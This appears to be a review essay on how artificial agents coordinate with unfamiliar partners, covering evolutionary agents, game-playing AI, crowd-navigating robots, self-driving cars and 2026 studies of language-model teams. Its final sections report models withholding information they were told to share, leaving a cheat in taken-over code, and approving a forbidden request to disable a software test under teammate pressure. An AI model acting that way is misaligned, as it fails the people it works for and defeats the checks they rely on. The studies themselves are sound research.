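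The traditional version works in the same way 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the replacement is a network in which each connection weight is the population's median for that weight. Barnes and colleagues chose 10% after preliminary trials in which lower rates had little effect and rates of 20% or 30% made the population too uniform to explore new behaviour.

The median is a loose way to represent tradition because the median network may behave in a way that no member of the population does. For example, if three networks have weights (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the median network is (1, 1), which matches none of them. This is less likely to be a problem in a population of close relatives, since the median will resemble most of them.

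Barnes and colleagues tried a third version, in which the replacement was a completely random network 10% of the time. Programmers have long added random individuals to keep a population varied. If traditional action worked only by disturbing the usual breeding, the random networks should have had a similar effect.

### What happened when agents met

Barnes and colleagues first took ten agents that had each learned to build the bridge alone and let them continue evolving in 30 random pairs. In every pair, at least one agent changed what it had learned. Most often, one of the two stopped building and used the other's bridge.

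Barnes and colleagues describe this as a loss of knowledge, but it is also a best response, because an agent whose partner reliably builds the bridge gets 1.0 by doing nothing and 0.7 by continuing to build. The real failures were periods when an agent got less than the 0.7 it had earned alone. In the most extreme pair, one agent was mostly unable to reach its goal for about 500,000 generations. With traditional action, the same pair had a shorter bad period and then settled into sharing. Another pair did worse with traditional action for about 100,000 generations, when both agents lost the ability to build. In most of the other pairs, one agent ended up exploiting the other with or without traditional action.

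A larger experiment started from random networks, with 100 runs of each version. Lone agents evolved for 500,000 generations and pairs for 1.5 million. The table shows their performance at the end, counting only one agent from each pair.

| | Goal-rational | With traditional action | With random newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff alone | 0.546 | 0.534 | 0.700 |
| Mean payoff in a pair | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.870 |
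| Built the bridge itself (0.7) | 23 | 20 | 42 |
| Shared the work (0.9) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Used the other's bridge (1.0) | 22 | 25 | 54 |
| Did not reach its goal | 50 | 54 | 0 |

Traditional action made no detectable difference to the payoff in pairs (*p* = 0.84). Random newcomers raised the payoff considerably, and every agent bred with them reached its goal. Hardly any agents ended up sharing under any of the three methods, so none led pairs to the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff.

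### Measuring volatility

Barnes and colleagues measured the volatility of the best network's payoff across generations in three ways: its standard deviation, the total size of its changes, and the number of changes. For example, if the payoff goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.11, the total change is 0.6, and the number of changes is 3.

| Median over 100 pairs | Goal-rational | With traditional action | With random newcomers |
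|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.041 |
| Total change | 4.6 | 2.7 | 85.1 |
| Number of changes | 10 | 7.5 | 187.5 |

All three medians were lower with traditional action than without it. In two-sided tests, the difference in standard deviation was just significant (*p* = 0.046), but the differences in total change (*p* = 0.19) and in the number of changes (*p* = 0.098) were not. Barnes and colleagues also count the number of changes as significantly lower, based on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.049). But they ran one-sided tests in both directions, and picking the favourable one halves the *p*-value without adding evidence. If the three measures were independent, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one came out below 0.05 by luck. They overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower, but the evidence is still marginal. All three effects are small by the usual standards.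 For agents living alone, traditional action made no significant difference to any of the measures.

Random newcomers greatly increased both the total change and the number of changes (*p* < 10⁻⁹). They made no significant difference to the standard deviation in pairs, and its mean was lower than with goal-rational agents (0.039 versus 0.059).

The stability measures can be misleading, because an agent that never learns to cross the river has a constant payoff of 0.5 and so a standard deviation of zero. An agent that gets 0.5 for the first half of the run and 1.0 for the second half has a standard deviation of 0.25, although its payoff changed only once and for the better. The highest standard deviations recorded for goal-rational and traditional agents in pairs were almost exactly 0.25. Barnes warns that the measures need to be read together with performance. Slightly more traditional agents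 than goal-rational ones ended without reaching their goal, so traditional agents may have been more stable partly because they got stuck more often.

Agents in populations with random newcomers also succeeded despite volatility. In the thesis, the best network in these populations reached its goal in about 99% of generations on average, and in 95% in the worst run. The averages were 37.5% for goal-rational agents and 36.7% for traditional ones.

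### Why value stability?

Barnes and colleagues prefer traditional action despite its lower payoffs because they worry about dependence. An agent that relies on bridges built by another gradually loses the ability to build its own. If its partner disappears or changes its behaviour, the agent has to relearn this from scratch, and it may never have known it was relying on anyone. The thesis adds that for systems such as traffic control or waste water management, people are likely to prefer reliable performance to the highest performance.

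This is a good reason to value independence, but the volatility measures don't capture independence, because a permanent free-rider counts as stable. At the end of the 100 runs, 25 traditional agents were using the other agent's bridge and 20 were building their own, compared with 22 and 23 for goal-rational agents. Traditional action therefore didn't make agents more independent, and the experiment didn't test what happens when a partner is removed.

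The payoffs can also be used to estimate when dependence would be a mistake. If the partner always builds but is absent for a share *a* of the time, an agent that never builds averages 0.5*a* + 1.0(1 − *a*), or 1 − 0.5*a*. An agent that always builds gets 0.7, so the free-rider does better on average unless the partner is absent more than 60% of the time. A designer who cares most about the worst case would choose the builder, since it never gets less than 0.7. But the designer can include that preference in the goal, for example by testing each agent with and without a partner and rewarding it for the worse of the two results. Goal-rational breeding would then favour agents that keep their skills.

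### Was goal-rationality the problem?

Even when acting alone, with no interference, 77 of 100 goal-rational agents failed to reach their goal. This result weakens the paper's conclusion more than any other. Adding a partner can't explain the failures, which suggest that the breeding method was poor at finding the solution.

The solution is hard to find because the first step towards it lowers an agent's payoff. An agent that only collects the nearby object gets 0.5. If a mutation makes it drop a single stone in the river, it gets 0.4, and it gets 0.7 only if it also drops a second stone in the right place and crosses. Breeding from winners therefore tends to eliminate agents that drop only one stone. A random newcomer can skip that stage, which probably explains why all 100 agents bred with newcomers learned to build the bridge alone. Replacing a failing network with the population's median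 doesn't help much if most of the population is stuck at 0.5.

Goal-rational agents did better in pairs than alone, with a mean payoff of 0.676 instead of 0.546. The comparison isn't quite fair, because pairs had three times as many generations, but 23 agents built their own bridge in both cases. The extra successes in pairs came from agents that shared the work or used the other's bridge. But the average in pairs was still below the 0.7 that any agent able to build a bridge can guarantee itself. An agent that settles for 0.5 when it could have 0.7 has not pursued its goal very well, in the sense used here.

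A defender of the first position could therefore cite this experiment. The biggest improvement in payoff came from better exploration, which has nothing to do with other agents. Silver and colleagues would say that the goal-rational agents needed to get better at maximising reward, and the newcomers did. The experiment does support the weaker claim that breeding for payoff can produce agents whose abilities depend on a partner they know nothing about.

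It is also doubtful whether the traditional agents did anything social. Barnes and colleagues say that the action is directed at the agent's own breeding population, not at the other agent. The two populations are separate, so the median contains no information about the partner's behaviour. The action resembles conformity within a family more than a convention between strangers. Weber would probably not have called it social action, since the network doesn't take account of anyone and the program only computes a median.

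The study also covers only two agents in one fixed layout. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may change drastically with another task or more agents, and they expect interference to become harder to withstand as the number of agents grows. In a talk on this work, they still recommended that intelligent machines exhibit social action beyond purely goal-rational behaviour. The experiment gives designers little reason to follow that advice to increase payoff, and only a weak reason to follow it to improve stability.

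### Later work on the river

No one seems to have independently replicated the result for traditional action. In the group's later work on the same river, *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2021), the networks had neurons that can regulate the signals passing through them. This lets an agent change its behaviour immediately when its surroundings change, without altering the connection weights that store what it has learned. Such agents had significantly higher payoffs and reached their goals more often, but their evolution was highly volatile. The thesis found that in highly variable environments, agents with this flexibility reached their goals more often and with less volatility. These agents still could not perceive one another. They benefited from responding quickly to changes in their surroundings, whether or not another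 agent had caused them.

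## Do agents trained without strangers fail with them?

Unlike the agents in the river world, agents in the games below can see what their partners do, but many have practised only with copies of themselves. They tend to do very well with those copies and badly with anyone else. In the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi, success means the partners' shared score. In Diplomacy it means the agent's own payoff, and for robots and cars it means getting through without hitting or blocking anybody.

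### How self-play creates private conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to explain the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. In self-play, one learning program controls both players, so it settles on some lever, perhaps the seventh, and scores 1 every time. Another team's program, trained the same way, may have settled on the third. Averaged over many such pairs, the score is 0.1, the same as for pulling levers at random.

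Self-play causes less trouble in competitive games than in cooperative ones. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) points out that in a zero-sum game each copy of the agent keeps looking for the other's weaknesses, so training keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, once the copies have found a strategy that works, neither has a reason to try anything else.

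Another player's mistakes also help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an agent in a competitive game expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human plays badly. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 and gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

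More computing power doesn't solve this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that a self-play agent that had to invent a language to talk to its partner would almost certainly not invent English.

### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that require different kinds of coordination. One is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they walk around it in the same direction.

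The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population whose members practised with one another. For a third kind, they recorded about 16 games between human pairs in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. A reinforcement learner then practised with this network as its partner. For testing, they trained a separate imitation on recordings the learner had never encountered.

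The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the imitation human. The agent that practised with a human model did far better with the imitation human. The gap was smaller with 60 real people, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The human-model agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two, and its overall advantage over self-play was significant (*p* = 0.01). Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In the ring, those agents stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

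The researchers addressed this by training the agent with a model of its partner built from human data. The finished agent doesn't consult that model when it plays, so a supporter of the first position could describe the model as a better training environment. A planning program that did consult a model while playing did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it had a slightly different model of human play.

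Carroll and colleagues also considered whether practising with imitation humans helps because they behave more erratically than trained agents, and so expose a learner to more situations, not because they resemble people. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many kitchens, which other researchers did six years later.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues looked for a remedy that needed no human data. Suppose that one of the ten levers pays only 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Agents trained by self-play will always choose one of the nine, because copies can agree on which. Strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine, so choosing among them earns an average of 1/9, or 0.11. Strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

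Their method, Other-Play, finds such choices by relabelling the game at random for one of the players during training. The agent maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the shared score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. "Pull the seventh lever" fails under this test, because the partner's seventh lever may be the agent's third. "Pull the lever that pays 0.9" survives every relabelling.

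Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues relabelled them, then paired agents from separate training runs.

| Training method | With its own training partner | With separately trained agents |
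|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a new partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play removed most such codes and barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners. Used alone, the card-prediction task, in which an agent works out whether each of its cards is playable, helped even more.

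Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with their best agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with their agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

Other-Play varies the training without using human data or a model of any particular partner. But the designer has to know which features of the game are interchangeable, and the method assumes that the partner comes from a similar process. In the corridor, both robots get 1.2 if they both keep left and 1 if they both keep right, so the sides are not interchangeable and Other-Play would send a robot left. In a building where everyone else keeps right, that robot would get nothing.

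Other-Play seems robust among agents that all use it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, simulated the differences that would arise if separate teams each programmed the method. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from 11 versions of the program scored an average of 4.85 with agents from other versions and 4.89 with agents from their own. These agents were strangers, but they shared a training method, which a robot and a pedestrian would not.

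### Varied partners and no human data

A designer who can't list a game's symmetries can train an agent with varied partners instead. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) called their version of this Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, and then trained a new agent with all 96 copies. The copies had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

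The new agent and an imitation human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the agent had practised with clumsy partners as well as fully trained ones, but only 4.7 when it had practised with fully trained partners alone. Increasing the number of self-play partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner, although their preference for it over the human-model agent was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). The human-model agent had little training data, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to train it.

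This result favours the first position. With no built-in theory of mind, the agent learned to adapt to people just by maximising its reward in an environment where adapting was worthwhile. Variety probably helped because people vary too. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring kitchen and found that people followed several different conventions.

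But all 96 training partners had learned, or were going to learn, to pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to cook only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Training with partners of varying skill had not prepared it for a partner with different preferences.

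### Staying close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of those squares for all players. The average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

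*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. In the full game, a single DORA among six agents trained on human games did no better than average. A single human-like agent among six DORAs lost badly. Each style of play seemed to depend on most of the other players sharing it.

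Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make. They first trained a network τ to imitate human games. Each player in their simulations then maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's own set of probabilities for its possible moves, KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ says how much that matters. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice is to play each move *a* with a probability proportional to

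τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

where Q(*a*) is the score the player expects from that move.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the player chooses B about 11% of the time. This rises to about 23% with λ at 0.1, and to almost always at 0.01. A player with a high λ therefore stays close to human habits, and lowering λ makes it more likely to depart from them for a small gain.

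The agent Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of high-λ and low-λ types, much like the lists of types that supporters of modelling use. It plays a low-λ strategy itself, because the best reply to human-like players isn't necessarily human-like.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each agent played 50 games. Every game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

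| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA (self-play only) | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than the agent trained as a best reply to imitated humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

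Diplodocus needed both human data and an explicit model of the other players. Agents that began as imitations of people and then continued with ordinary self-play drifted away from human play, so human data at the start of training was not enough. Diplomacy is harder to reconcile with the first position than Overcooked is, because agents that practiced only with copies of themselves would never have learned which of the game's many equilibria people use.

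### Many kitchens instead of many partners

By 2025, researchers had begun to doubt that Overcooked was a good test of coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents partly on situations that an unknown partner might cause. This removed much of the difficulty of playing with strangers, and they concluded that agents had failed largely because they kept landing in situations they had never seen. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. In the new version of the game, which hides some information from each cook, seeing every situation in training was not enough for agents to coordinate with strangers.

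Jha and colleagues ran the experiment Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and trained an agent in them by self-play, with no other partners. The agent could not memorise a route such as "go to the third counter and turn left", because the counters' positions varied between kitchens.

The agent trained in many kitchens played with 80 people in two kitchens where it had not trained. It scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent, a specialist trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, another specialist, which learns to predict its partner's actions and trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random. People still rated the many-kitchens agent as the better partner, and it bumped into them least often. In 100 newly generated kitchens with unfamiliar AI partners, both specialists scored zero.

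So an agent can learn to deal with strangers without meeting one, at least in this game. But *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found limits to the approach in a foraging task similar to the lever game, where there are two goals and two agents score only if they stand on the same one. With new partners in new locations, the agent trained in many environments scored only about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners.

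Zhang and colleagues trained that second agent in two stages. They first trained a population of partners, each by self-play across many generated environments, and then had the new agent practise with all of them, also across many environments. They also made it predict its surroundings one step ahead. In a shared kitchen, those surroundings depend partly on what the partner does, so the agent had to learn to anticipate its partner. Without the prediction task, its scores with unfamiliar agents were clearly lower.

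In November 2026, they reported that this agent scored significantly higher than five others in games with 73 people, although it had never trained in the two kitchens used in the games. The players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. E3T, which had beaten the many-kitchens agent in 2025, was not among the five.

This is the strongest recent result for varied training, and it partly supports both sides. The agent used no human data, and nobody told it that its partner had beliefs or goals. But the designers added a component because they expected it to help with partners, and a capable learner shouldn't need that kind of help if the first position is right.

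In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block off some of a game's states during training to create virtual environments, and report good results with human partners. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reward agents for looking at the same objects, since strangers share the scene even if they have no code in common.

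### Hanabi with human-like partners

Hanabi remains the harder test, because a hint can mean almost anything. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games, and released 1,858 of those games for others to train on. The table gives various agents' average scores when paired with the stand-ins. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero, which is a stricter rule than Hu and colleagues used.

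| Training method | Human games used | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 0 | 21.04 |
| Practice with imitated humans | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |

The stand-ins scored 22.76 with each other. An agent that practised with an imitation based on all the human games scored 22.59, so plentiful human data brought it close to the stand-ins' score.

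Off-Belief Learning came close without any. At its lowest level, the agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if they were chosen at random, so a hint means only what it literally says. Each higher level interprets them as moves by a player one level below. The method builds in an assumption about how a partner's moves carry information, which puts it closer to the second position. It doesn't vary partners or environments. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, also got competitive results by training a series of reasoning levels all at once.

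Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, even with 144 saved partners, although Dizdarević and colleagues could train only one such agent. Training with varied partners helps if some of them resemble the real one, and Hanabi has far more possible codes to cover.

A simpler change to ordinary training may achieve more. Programmers often give a learner a small bonus for acting somewhat randomly, so that it keeps exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same strategy, whatever its starting point. In practice, much larger bonuses than usual produced the best scores yet when separately trained agents played Hanabi together. According to the paper, the shared strategy isn't always the best one available.

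People also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data outscored Hanabi experts when each played with unfamiliar people. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, did better than the agents only when paired with other experts.

### Robots that freeze in a crowd

A robot in a crowd can fail with strangers even if it predicts each person's movements well. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A typical planner predicted where each pedestrian would go and looked for a path that avoided everyone. In a dense crowd it found no such path, so the robot stopped or made pointless detours, while people walked through the same crowd without difficulty.

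Many engineers blamed uncertainty, because the area a pedestrian might occupy grows the further ahead the robot looks. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of individuals would not solve the problem. Suppose a robot needs a 1-metre gap, and a row of people is walking towards it with gaps of 0.8 metres. If the robot predicted exactly where each person would walk in its absence, it would conclude that it could not get through. But people make room, and if two neighbours each move 10 centimetres aside, the gap is wide enough.

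Their solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, based on where each seems to be heading. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much space they keep, and α, just below 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99 and *h* at 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.4 when they are half a metre apart and 0.99 at a metre and a half. This makes combinations in which people collide very improbable, while those in which everyone shifts a little remain likely. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it.

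Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria (*Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, 2015). A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best joint planner, which expected people to make room.

The remedy here was a limited, explicit model of other people. It represents how their movements depend on one another, but not what they believe. It can go wrong when someone doesn't respond as expected, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone, so the robot has to keep updating its forecast as it moves.

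### Self-driving cars among human drivers

Self-driving cars can freeze as well. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. It waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. The car was following the traffic rules, but the drivers were also using an unwritten convention that inching forward claims the next turn.

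Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since made its cars more assertive. In 2025, one of its product managers told the San Francisco Chronicle that assertive driving makes a car more predictable, because it does what other people on the road expect. Later that year, another told The Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", and that it had needed this to expand its service in San Francisco's busy traffic. Waymo was in effect claiming that following local conventions helps both the car and the drivers around it.

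Some complaints concern the same change. Passengers and other road users told reporters about cars that pulled away quickly, changed lanes abruptly or edged towards people on crossings. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver.

A more serious complaint came from Austin, Texas, where the school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses while children were getting on or off. Federal regulators were already investigating a similar case in Atlanta, and in December 2025 the company announced a software recall. Nobody has shown that the push for assertiveness caused these errors. The cars may simply have failed to recognise that they had to stop for the buses.

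The benefits are also hard to attribute. A study by Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of those miles came before the reports of bolder driving, so the study shows that the earlier, more cautious cars were safe, but not whether the newer style is. Judging the newer style would require comparing crash rates and traffic delays on the same streets before and after the change.

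## Does social competence come with general ability?

Most of the game-playing agents in the previous section practised a single game, so narrow experience might explain their trouble with strangers. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people dealing with one another, and developers then train them on many kinds of task. According to the first position, social competence comes with general ability, so more capable models should also be better at working with others. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and reached conflicting answers. They measured success by the group's result in studies of teamwork, and by the agent's own payoff compared with other players' in competitive games.

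### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to remove every reason not to cooperate. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds at an imaginary company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request and send information as often as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy.

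The researchers told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. An agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information did not affect it. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained nothing by withholding. An agent rationally pursuing the company's goal should therefore send whatever information others ask for.

The best policy is to ask for everything that is missing, answer every request, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A short program that followed this policy finished 204 on average. The table shows each model's finished tasks as a share of that average. In the last two columns, software took over part of the work.

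| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 finished only 17% of the possible tasks, while the weaker o3-mini finished 50%. Yadav and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Across the eight models, the correlation between this rating and the number of finished tasks was only 0.16.

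### Unable or unwilling?

A group can fail at this job because its agents don't ask for what they need, or because they don't answer one another. Automating either the requests or the answers helps to tell these failures apart. When software sends all the requests, an agent only has to answer them and submit its finished tasks, so a low score suggests that it is unwilling to share. When software answers every request truthfully, an agent only has to ask and submit, so a low score suggests that it is unable to do the job. The results suggest that o3 was able to do the job but unwilling to share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking.

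The notes that agents wrote to themselves each round support the diagnosis of o3. About 39% of its notes contained language of deliberate withholding or bargaining, compared with none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the company had no market. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. At that rate, an agent whose task needs four pieces of information would get all four at the first attempt only 13% of the time.

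The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Automating its requests lowered its score from 50% to 17%, although receiving more requests gives an agent no new reason to refuse them. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. It submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Even o3 left more than half of its completed tasks unsubmitted when software made the requests, but submitted all of them when software gave the replies. So some of what looks like unwillingness to share may be trouble handling many messages at once.

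Yadav and colleagues then tried some simple remedies. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised the o3 group's output from 34 tasks to 100. Telling agents the best policy raised the GPT-5-mini group's output from 79 to 157. Hiding other agents' revenues, some shared messages and the agent's own past notes helped several weaker groups but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because its agents had been using that information to coordinate.

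The researchers conclude that explicit instructions help models that are unable to do the job, and payments help models that are unwilling. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this pattern, because it seemed able but unwilling, yet gained more from the instructions than from the payment. It may not have inferred that maximising total revenue meant answering every request.

Instructions also helped in Hernandez and Wilson's *PARLEY* (2026), where pairs of agents running on the older GPT-4o worked on puzzles in which each could see or do something the other couldn't. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of conversations, and in 70.5% after the researchers added advice on avoiding six common failures. In both studies, then, the models had abilities they did not use until a designer prompted them.

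### A test for teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer link between capability and teamwork. The researchers tested 19 models on their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, released in November 2026, which contains 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork. They adapted the tasks from accident reports, clinical cases, coding tests, negotiations and other sources.

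The model joins a small team in which one teammate follows a script. The other teammates run on older language models. Each task comes in three versions:

1. The model works alone and has all the facts.
2. It works in a team, and the scripted teammate behaves well.
3. It works in a team, and the scripted teammate creates a problem.

In the second version of takeover tasks, the model instead starts the work itself. A model's score as a teammate counts only the tasks it solved alone, so being weak at chemistry doesn't lower it. Software checks the outcome of each task. Language-model judges classify the tested model's messages, which determines what the scripted teammate says next.

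The table shows average scores out of 100 for the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Problem in the team | Flagship models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 78 |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| A teammate doesn't realise that a fact they hold is important | 88 | 30 |
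| A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 | 53 |
| The model takes over work in which a weaker model cheated or made a false record | 81 | 45 |
| Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73 | 16 |
| A teammate who holds a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| A teammate pushes for a worse deal in a negotiation | 16 | 25 |

Every model solved most of the tasks when the scripted teammate behaved well. When that teammate created a problem, scores fell by 20 to 47 points. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score at default settings, 76.6. The flagship models were very good at refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct, which their developers train them to do. They were much less reliable at getting an upset colleague to rejoin the work.

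### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Some models failed because they never noticed the problem, and others noticed it but didn't deal with it. Wu and colleagues found that the model had recognised the problem in 46% of 5,415 failed runs. The true share may be higher, because they counted only recognition that the model put into words.

When models failed in situations where a colleague was upset, held an important fact or needed help that nobody had requested, it was usually because they didn't notice. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each given two tasks that both could do alone. In the first, a supplier told a purchasing team that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave had an £18,640 order planned for that day. Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Opus read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In the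 second task, which was to schedule surgery, Opus checked a colleague's list and moved a patient with a latex allergy to the safe first slot, while Astra never opened the list.

These failures seem to happen because the agents don't look for unmet needs. In Castelfranchi's terms, an agent can't adopt a colleague's goal without knowing about it. In an earlier round with six models, the models acted on an unmet need in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed one. The three closed models in that round took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet simulated workdays and 72% on busy ones.

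Under pressure, models more often recognised the problem and then gave way or left it unsolved. The flagship models failed 56 of 165 attempts to take over coding work from a model that had cheated. The cheat remained in the final code in 44 of them, although many of the models had pointed it out. Support from more teammates also made some models more compliant. Opus approved a forbidden request to disable a software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more teammates backed it. With 15 neutral teammates the rate was 8%, so the increase came from the support rather than the size of the team. Three of the five flagship models never approved the request.

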